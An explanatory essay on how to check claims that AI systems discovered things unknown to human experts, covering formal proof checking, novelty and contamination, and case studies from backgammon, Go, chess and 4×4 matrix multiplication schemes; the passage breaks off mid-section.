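# Verifying claims that AI systems discovered strategies unknown to human experts

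## What it means to say that an AI found something new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in print, as The Decoder reported. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a later paper co-written by OpenAI researchers, credits the model with "locating previously published solutions" to ten problems.

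Claims that a machine found something no human knew are much older than GPT-5. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces machine discovery back to the 1960s. BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues described in 1987, fitted equations to measurements and arrived at forms of well-known scientific laws. King considers Adam, a robot his group built to study yeast, the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and running the experiments itself. Claims have since become more ambitious. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer-checkable version of the proof is reportedly about 17 million lines long, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical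 Research*.

Researchers have claimed that AI systems discovered new board game moves, algorithms and chemical compounds. Checking such a claim means comparing what the system produced with what people already knew. This is difficult, partly because "AI discovered X" combines several claims.

### Five claims in one sentence

Anyone who says that an AI system discovered something is claiming that the result is correct, that it means what people take it to mean, that it is new, that it was hard to find, and that the system found it without human help. Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true. The following five cases are hypothetical.

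Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has fitted fifty circles of different sizes into a smaller square than anyone had managed. Specialists have worked on this packing for years, nobody has published one as tight, and no human guided the search. But the program rounded its coordinates, and two of the circles overlap in the ninth decimal place, so the result is wrong.

Another system proves that a fast method always finds a delivery route within five per cent of the shortest. The system produced the whole proof, which is sound, original and difficult. But the proof defines a "road map" as one in which every street runs in both directions, and no newspaper mentions this condition. The proof therefore doesn't establish the claim as reported, which readers would take to include cities with one-way streets.

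Suppose a chemistry system proposes a molecule to block an enzyme that is hard to block, and laboratory tests confirm that it works. A doctoral student in Łódź made the same molecule in 1974, after four years of failures, and described it in a thesis that nobody digitized. The system's result is not new, but it passes the other tests of a discovery, because the molecule works, the problem was hard, and the system had no access to the thesis.

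A result can also be new without having been difficult to find, which is just as hard to notice. Suppose an AI system solves a problem about sets of whole numbers that has been listed as open since 1968, and no earlier solution exists because nobody tried to find one. A graduate student given the same problem solves it the same day. This is a neglected problem, one that stayed open mainly because few people worked on it.

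In the last case, a system proves a theorem that a whole field had failed to prove. The session log contains thirty failed attempts, after which the mathematician using the system suggests counting the triangles in two different ways. That suggestion is the main idea of the proof, so the system did not find the proof unaided.

In real projects the claims tend to fail one after another. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on the 700 Erdős problems that one online list then marked as open. Human reviewers reached a definite verdict on 200 candidate solutions and found 137 wrong. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The literature already held solutions to eight of the remaining 13 problems. The team's experts judged that none of the other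 five solutions amounted to a research paper. An announcement of 63, 13 or 5 solutions would have been accurate.

Claims about difficulty and autonomy have the fewest established methods for checking them. The best evidence that a problem was difficult is usually a history of serious attempts by capable people, and the length of time it has been on a list of open problems is a poor substitute. Erdős left a rough scale for his own problems. He offered $10 or $25 for some and thousands of dollars for those he thought important or difficult, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

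To assess autonomy, King proposes that evaluators classify human interventions by importance, so that replacing a reagent bottle does not count the same as supplying the decisive idea. Many interventions fall in between. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little headway when they described a problem as unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Such wording adds no mathematics, but the two still had to work out that the model needed it, choose the problems and find someone able to judge the output.

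### What a computer check settles

Mathematics has an unusually good tool for the first of the five claims: the formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Lean's kernel, the small part that does the checking, takes a statement, a proof, and the definitions and axioms they rest on, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. People still have to confirm that the axioms are the usual ones, because a loose set-up can let through a placeholder for a missing step. Once they have done so, correctness is settled, regardless of the proof's length or origin.

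A person has to confirm that the formally proved statement is the one people meant because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". This statement check can go wrong in small ways. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem with a minus sign may assert something its author never intended. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is easy to prove but applies to nothing. Such errors are common enough to matter. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, cite an audit of five widely copied sets of Lean test problems that certified 398 defects, including false statements and statements that apply to nothing. Liu records a dispute over whether the Lean statement of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe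 fluid flow, matches the informal one.

A careful project checks formal statements in a separate stage from their proofs. For *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers examined the definitions, assumptions and conclusion of each milestone separately from its proof. They kept the final statements out of the files of supporting argument, so that a reader could see what Lean had to prove without reading how an agent proved it. They also recorded the mathematical source of each statement and any later change to it.

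Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is correct but not whether the result is new. Its inputs include no dates or bibliography, so it would accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem as readily as a proof of something nobody had thought of. In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a team of Claude agents had written in eleven days. The proof is correct, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

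Absence from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, is not enough to make a theorem new. Porto (2026) explains in *Beyond Correctness* that this test would count trivial statements nobody bothered to write down, as well as theorems that mathematicians had published but never formalized. Outside mathematics, the habit of checking correctness first and novelty later, or never, seems just as strong. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had any stated method of checking novelty. The 38% figure is rough because the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code.

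### Four bodies of knowledge

A strategy is new if no human had already found it, whether they published it, recorded it privately or used it without writing it down. Nobody can search everything humans have found, so a claim of novelty is always a claim about a particular named body of knowledge. Four such bodies of knowledge matter here.

The published record is the easiest to search. It includes papers, preprints, patents and databases, and in practice also exam questions and old newsletters. A search can find an earlier result but can never prove that none exists. After GPT-5.2 and a proof tool called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum member skilled at finding old solutions searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this and acknowledges that an earlier solution may still exist. Earlier solutions can be hard to find. Feng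 and colleagues found the answer to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realized they had solved it. A claim can also be missing from the literature because it is false, as *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

Specialists know a good deal that was never published, such as a trick that everyone in a subfield uses or a special case that follows at once from a familiar theorem. The way to find this knowledge is to ask them. Feng and colleagues once counted nine new solutions among their results, but the count fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They think it quite plausible that humans had found even those five years ago and never published them because they seemed too minor.

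Unpublished work is especially hard to find, since it consists of drafts, notebooks, private talks and company files that few people may have seen. If the author is dead or barred by contract from sharing it, asking around will not turn it up. It can also be recent and valuable. Liu notes that when OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

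The model's training data overlaps with all three but matches none of them exactly. It lacks the thesis from Łódź, and it may contain a draft that an author left in a public folder and that no other person ever read. So a result can be in the published record but not in the training data, like the molecule, or in the training data but not in the published record, like a theorem that a model repeats from that draft. A patent examiner has reason to care most about the published record. Someone who wants to know what the system can do needs to know what was in its training data, and even a thorough literature search won't show that.

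Contamination is a model's exposure to the answer, or to work close to it, through training data, prompts or search. It can happen even when the answer is private. First Proof tested AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private. Porto reports that in one round, several AI solutions were translations of published proofs of similar results, down to the terminology and notation, with no citation.

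Contamination is also hard to rule out afterwards. Feng and colleagues read their agent's reasoning logs for three solutions that turned out to exist already, and saw no sign that it had copied them from the source. They could not rule out that the solutions had entered through training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". A provenance record, which logs what the model was trained on, shown and told, would help. Jiang and colleagues observe that laboratories often release a proof but withhold the model, the prompts and the failed attempts, so outsiders can check the theorem but cannot reconstruct how the system reached it.

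### Rediscovery, transfer and new methods

Once checkers know roughly what humans already had, they can sort the result into one of three kinds. This works better on single claims than on whole papers because, as *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues, most papers, including those regarded as highly original, are not new in every part. One manuscript can contain a new theorem, a borrowed main tool and a lemma from 1950.

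A rediscovery is a result that the AI system presents as new although humans already had it. It adds nothing to human knowledge, but it can be strong evidence of ability if contamination has been ruled out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes an imaginary system called MathZero, which would receive only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. Its results would be impressive even though every theorem it proved was already known, whereas a system with access to all of mathematics would have to prove something new to be as impressive.

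Transfer is the use of a known method on a problem where nobody had applied it. Transfers vary widely. At the low end, Feng and colleagues' agent solved Erdős problem 652 by immediately reducing it to results already in the literature. At the high end, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. King similarly distinguishes superficial reuse, such as running the same optimizer on new parameters, from recognizing that a problem needs an entirely different representation.

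A new method is a technique that prior work does not contain. This is the hardest label to justify, because almost every technique has precursors and a critic can usually name one. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished combining familiar ideas, exploring within an existing style of thought, and transforming that style, and defined each by the process that generates the idea. Outsiders mostly see an AI system's product and have to guess at the process, which is one more reason to want a provenance record.

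Forecasters of AI capability care about these differences because retrieval, recombination and invention imply different things about future progress. Retrieval improves as a system covers more of the human record, but it cannot go beyond that record. A model that finds forgotten solutions, as GPT-5 did in October 2025, is useful, but its finds are poor evidence of how it would do on a question nobody has answered. Recombination can produce new results because people have never tried most known methods on most open problems. A system that can easily match the two could keep producing them for years, probably starting with neglected problems and slowing down where the necessary tool does not exist. Invention is not limited to existing methods, so good evidence of it would be a reason to expect AI systems to contribute in fields where those methods are no longer enough, including AI research.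 Forecasters will expect too much if they mistake retrieval for invention, and too little if they dismiss an independent rediscovery as retrieval.

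## Go, chess and backgammon, where AI moves can be compared with records of human play

Unlike most fields, board games have rules that fix who wins, and strong players have recorded their games for generations. Anyone can look up whether a move had appeared before and, with enough computing power, estimate whether it was good. But the records hold only the moves that people played, and players may have known a missing move for years and rejected it every time.

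### TD-Gammon's opening plays

In backgammon, two players each roll dice to race fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start, or block enemy checkers with pairs of checkers. A win before the opponent has removed any checkers counts double.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that training repeatedly moved the network's estimate for each position closer to its estimate for the next one, and at the end of a game closer to the actual result. A version that received only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The stronger versions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand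 to encode expert concepts, but they were not trained on experts' moves.

By 1995 TD-Gammon played almost as well as the best humans. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Experts therefore had reason to look closely when its choices differed from theirs.

TD-Gammon and human experts differed on, among other things, the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called the slot, risks a hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to the split, which uses the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers.

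In 1992 Robertie published a test of the two plays, the slot and the split, in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*. He used a rollout, in which a program starts from the position after each play, finishes the game thousands of times with different dice, and averages the points won to estimate the position's equity, or expected value. The split had the higher estimated equity. A few top players then tried it in tournaments and did well, others copied them, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

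The rollout has a weakness, because TD-Gammon both proposed the play and evaluated it. If the program played badly after a slot, the slot would look worse than it is. Tesauro considered this problem and reported that experts had found rollouts reliable in most ordinary positions, even when the program was only of intermediate strength. The tournament results are a more independent check because humans played both sides, but they are less rigorous, since players may adopt a move partly because others have.

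TD-Gammon changed the ranking of two known plays, the split and the slot. Experts had argued over opening rolls for decades, and a roll allows about twenty legal plays on average, so they must have considered the split and preferred the slot.

Another case comes closer to a new idea. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy checker and two to build a block, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two moves to advance a pair of checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional standards, this gave up a better defensive position and a better block. TD-Gammon's rollout put its play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, a large margin for a single decision. Its choice led experts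 to conclude that the 17 point was generally a better place to hold than most of them had realized, though the evidence still came mainly from the program's own rollouts.

### Move 37 and the figure of one in ten thousand

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. The 37th move of the second game has become the standard example of a machine finding something that humans had not.

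AlphaGo, playing Black against Lee Sedol, moved away from a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone next to a single white one elsewhere, a move called a shoulder hit. Go players commonly used shoulder hits against stones on the third line from the edge, but this white stone was on the fourth, where convention held that the move gave White too much territory. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a *Wired* report that the move "may have made sense in another situation". The report also quotes Fan Hui, the European champion, as saying he had never seen a human play it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply.

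According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, DeepMind's engineers looked into the algorithm and estimated that a human would have played move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind had first trained on recorded games between strong human players. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, and training raised the probability of the move the human had made. The figure is therefore a prediction of what players like those in the training games would do. It is not a count of how often anyone had played the move, and the exact position had almost certainly never occurred before.

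About 325 points on the board were empty at that stage, so a player choosing at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 tries. The network gave the move a probability about thirty times lower. Most legal moves in a Go position are pointless, and a good predictor of human play gives very many of them tiny probabilities, so a brilliant move and an absurd one can have the same figure. The evidence that move 37 was good came from the rest of AlphaGo, which searched ahead and estimated who would win, and more weakly from the result of the game, which depended on many other moves.

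Humans can also find moves that have a low probability. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a player will choose one of them about once in fifty such positions. Lee's move 78, which helped him win game four, also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo*. Since Lee played it, a probability that low does not mean that humans don't know a move.

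The prediction is also weak evidence of why people avoid a move. They may never have thought of it, or they may have considered it and judged it bad, as backgammon experts did with the split. The astonishment of the commentators and Fan Hui is better evidence that the idea was unfamiliar, because they were specialists. Nobody seems to have followed up by asking a range of professionals whether they had considered fourth-line shoulder hits, or by searching old games for similar ones.

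### Counting new moves in professional Go

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether professional Go players played differently after AlphaGo. It uses 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game because players seem to learn from AI mainly in that phase.

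They defined a game's novel move as the first one that makes its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. The game's Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose novel move comes early scores high. The invented games below show how the measure works. Each pair of letters names a point on the board, Black moves first, and the database starts with only the games from 1962 and 1988.

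| Game | Opening moves | First new move | Novelty Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | dd, pp, dp, pd, qf, nc | (on record) | (on record) |
| 1988 | dd, pp, dp, pd, nq, qn | (on record) | (on record) |
| 2018 | dd, pp, dp, fc | move 4 (fc) | 60 − 4 = 56 |
| 2019 | dd, pp, dp, pd, nq, fc | move 6 (fc) | 60 − 6 = 54 |
| 2020 | dp, pp, dd, pd | move 1 (dp) | 60 − 1 = 59 |

The 2020 game gets the highest score because no earlier game began with dp. But after four moves its board is the same as in the 1962 game, with Black on dd and dp and White on pp and pd. Under a measure based on sequences, a known position reached in a different order counts as new.

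In the real data, 99% of openings had become new by move 21. By this definition, move 37 is new in nearly every professional Go game, even when it is an ordinary move. Checking a game database can show that a move was not new, but finding no match means very little that late in a game.

Shin and colleagues therefore scored move quality separately, using KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. For each of the 5.8 million moves, KataGo simulated 10,000 ways the game might go, 58 billion in total. They compared the win rate after the human's move with the rate after KataGo's own choice. The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 97.

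The index of move quality was almost flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The Novelty Index had been drifting down, as expected when a growing database leaves fewer sequences unplayed, but it jumped after 2016 as professionals left known sequences earlier.

A regression links the two changes, controlling for player and move number. Before superhuman AI, a game's novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which left novel moves 0.09 points behind. Novel moves therefore went from clearly worse than other moves to roughly as good, but the regression does not show that they became better.

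Professionals might simply have memorized the moves of AI programs. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved as well.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, where almost every position is new to the players and memory should help little, and again found improvement.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line. Those had improved too.
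- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the change, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The last test most directly addresses who found the new moves, but only partially. At sixty moves a game, 600,000 moves come to about 10,000 games, and a professional studying with an AI program can look at many lines outside that set. Someone who learned a general idea from the program and used it in a different position would also pass as an innovator.

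The cause is also uncertain. All professionals gained access to the new programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and anything else that changed in professional Go around 2016 and 2017 would affect the same data. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the improvement. Measuring move quality with KataGo is another problem, because it belongs to the same family of self-taught programs that professionals now train with. Players who picked up those programs' habits of play, including their mistakes, would score better on KataGo's evaluation.

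In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who trains with AI, disputes that experts now perform better and argues that the study's own data show AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The novelty result is more reliable than the quality result, because new sequences can be counted from the game record without an AI judge.

### Looking for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero

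Shin and colleagues measured what humans played after AI arrived. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero itself. This DeepMind program learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its ideas could not have come from human games.

People may already know a concept that AlphaZero worked out on its own. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training. Anyone looking for new concepts has to exclude these rediscoveries.

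Schut and colleagues began with positions that were likely to require advanced knowledge. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two disagreed about the best move. The versions disagreed because of something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

They then looked for the concept behind each of the stronger version's plans. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching ahead through possible continuations. Every position in a continuation produces a long list of numbers, the activations, in each layer of the network. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the line that AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ₜ for those in a line that it considered and rated lower. A concept is a vector v, a direction in the space of activations, that solves this problem:

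minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step, or at most as present when the plan works by preventing something. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept compact. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, to make it less likely that v captured noise.

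This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, the team collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector satisfies the constraints. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

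The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games, and positions from AlphaZero's own games, through AlphaZero's network and compared the resulting activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. In another, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The differences are small, about 5% and 3%, but they suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games did not.

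For each concept, they then measured how well a combination of directions from the human games could reproduce v, and did the same with directions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error from the human directions minus the error from AlphaZero's. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions the comparison used. The rule sets no minimum gap, so a concept with errors of 0.30 and 0.29 at every step would pass, just like one with errors of 0.30 and 0.05. This filter removed a further 27.1%. Together, the two filters let through a little under 2% of the candidates.

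The comparison is clever because it needs no human labels. But it counts a concept as "new" only in the narrow sense that AlphaZero's network represents it better with its own games than with a sample of grandmaster games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent reason to look in late layers. In a different chess network, the early layers matched human-labelled concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and the deeper layers with only 50–65%. But a list of labelled concepts covers only part of what a grandmaster knows, so a poor match with the list does not show that a concept is unknown to human experts.

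### What four grandmasters could show

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. In the third, they attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

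| Grandmaster | Before seeing solutions | After seeing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

World champions missed three quarters of the first batch, which shows that even the best players do not readily find these moves. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

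The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, tied for three and fell for two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles, so the standard error should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. At best, the gain would still be more than two standard errors from zero, but the result is much less secure than it would be with the published error. The 13 concepts also come from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

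The study's other main weakness is that it had no control group. No grandmaster solved a second batch without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or after studying solutions to unrelated puzzles. Part of the gain may therefore come from practice with the format or from an easier second batch, although random allocation of the puzzles makes a large difference in difficulty less likely. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that such experienced players already look for non-obvious ideas. Oddly, they ran the relevant control on the AI student, comparing concept puzzles with random positions, but did not run one on the humans.

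The study is even weaker evidence that the concepts were unknown. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn push weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, as Schut and colleagues say, and players have sacrificed queens for centuries. They say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combined known ideas in positions where human principles suggest other moves.

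A chess blogger on Lichess offers a simpler explanation in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Grandmasters often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. AlphaZero calculates better, so it can tell when the idea works. If so, the puzzles are evidence of a gap in calculation and little evidence about concepts. This explanation fits the bishop puzzle well, since the point of the first move appears only at the end of a long forced line. It does less to explain why studying a few solutions would help with new puzzles, unless the gain came from practice or priming.

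The study's best evidence on whether the ideas were new to experts is the grandmasters' comments, because grandmasters know what strong players know. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural". But a player could say this just because the position was unfamiliar, and four players cannot speak for everyone who has studied such positions.

Outsiders cannot rerun the novelty filter because DeepMind keeps AlphaZero's code and games proprietary, but it published all the puzzles from the study. Another group could give these puzzles to more grandmasters, show AlphaZero's solutions to only half of the players, and afterwards ask all of them which moves they had considered and why they had rejected them. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the gain came from practice, and the players' answers would help distinguish moves they had never thought of from moves they had considered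 and miscalculated.

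## Algorithms for matrix multiplication, sorting, packing and optimization

An algorithm is easier to judge than a chess plan, because a program can check its answers and count its steps. Judging whether it is new is harder and depends mostly on the baseline, the earlier result that the developers compare it with. A baseline that is out of date, or that comes from a slightly different problem, can make a known result look like a record.

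### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven multiplications but more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can multiply two 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in all, compared with 64 for the textbook method.

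The same trick extends any 4×4 scheme to larger matrices. If the scheme uses r multiplications, an n×n product takes roughly n to the power log₄ r multiplications. This exponent is 3 for the textbook's 64 multiplications, 2.807 for 49, 2.792 for 48 and 2.777 for 47. Matrices with about a million rows need ten rounds of splitting into 4×4 blocks, so going from 49 to 48 removes 19% of the multiplications, since (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81.

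A scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices is easy to check. Each product in the scheme multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The weights are right if they satisfy the 4,096 Brent equations, which a computer can test in a moment. Finding the weights is much harder, because a scheme with 48 products has 2,304 of them. Nobody knows the smallest possible number of products, though *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) puts it between 34 and 48.

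In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero that searched for matrix multiplication schemes as if playing a game. It found a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme that works modulo 2 can be off by even numbers in the Brent equations, in which case it doesn't work for ordinary numbers.

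AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It used Gemini language models to rewrite a program, scored each new version and kept the promising ones for further rewriting (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). For matrix multiplication, the evolving program searched for the weights of a multiplication scheme. It started as a standard gradient-based search, and the team rewarded versions that reached fewer products, or reached them from more random starting points. They rounded the weights to integers and half-integers to make the scheme exact. One evolved program found a 48-product scheme for complex numbers, which may include the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues wrote that beating 49 outside arithmetic such as modulo 2 had been an open problem for 56 years, and that AlphaEvolve was the first method to reach 48 for complex matrices.

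### Older schemes with 46 multiplications

Waksman in 1970, and Rosowski much later, had published schemes that multiply two 4×4 matrices with only 46 multiplications. They seem to refute the claim, but they solve a different problem. Both improve on an idea of Shmuel Winograd's from 1968, which rests on this identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left side only two, but the right side can still save multiplications overall. x₁x₂ involves only a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only a column of the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. In the 4×4 case, each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two products that combine row and column entries, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two reusable products each, which makes 16 more, for a total of 48. Waksman and Rosowski saved another two.

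Multiplying out the right side gives y₂x₂ where the left side has x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the identity fails when the entries are blocks. The 46-product schemes therefore work for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of numbers, but not recursively for larger ones. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such schemes in a footnote and exclude them for this reason. These schemes don't refute their claim, but a headline announcing the fewest multiplications ever for 4×4 matrices would be wrong.

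### A 48-product scheme from 2024

A more serious objection is that at least two of the 14 improvements counted by Novikov and colleagues were measured against outdated baselines. They gave the best known multiplication counts as 49 for two 4×4 matrices and 33 for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 one. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) had already reported a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications, and its abstract also lists a scheme with 32 for the second case. The journal received that paper in March 2024, fourteen months before DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

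Kaporin's result was numerical. The paper's reference list includes a verification of the 4×4 scheme that Kaporin describes as "exact up to the floating point tolerance", meaning that the equations hold to within rounding error. In principle, a numerical solution can come very close without any exact solution nearby. This doubt does not arise for AlphaEvolve's scheme, because its weights are half-integers. But *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) treats Kaporin's scheme as a genuine complex algorithm with 48 multiplications.

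They also show that the two schemes are different. You can make many schemes from one by choosing invertible matrices U, V and W and applying (UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹, which changes the weights but not the number of products. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) used such a change to turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational weights. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of this kind can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme, so AlphaEvolve's scheme cannot be a transformed copy of it.

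| 4×4 scheme | Multiplications | Where it works | Exponent if applied recursively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen twice (1969) | 49 | all the usual number systems | 2.807 |
| Waksman (1970), Rosowski | 46 | only when the entries commute | cannot recurse |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| Kaporin | 48 | complex numbers | 2.792 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | complex numbers | 2.792 |
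| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | any system that allows division by 2 | 2.792 |

The 48-multiplication count for complex matrices was a rediscovery, but AlphaEvolve's particular scheme was new. It has proved more useful than Kaporin's because it led to a rational version. Later authors have been slow to distinguish the count from the scheme. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still presents AlphaEvolve's scheme as the first with 48 products, while Dumas and colleagues mention Kaporin's "previous similar result" in a footnote.

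### What people found next

Mathematicians also improved on DeepMind's records with simpler search methods. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, published theirs two months after AlphaTensor. Write a·b→c for a product of the sums a and b that contributes to the outputs c. When two products share the factor a, the search can replace

a·b→c and a·b′→c′ with a·(b + b′)→c and a·b′→(c′ − c).

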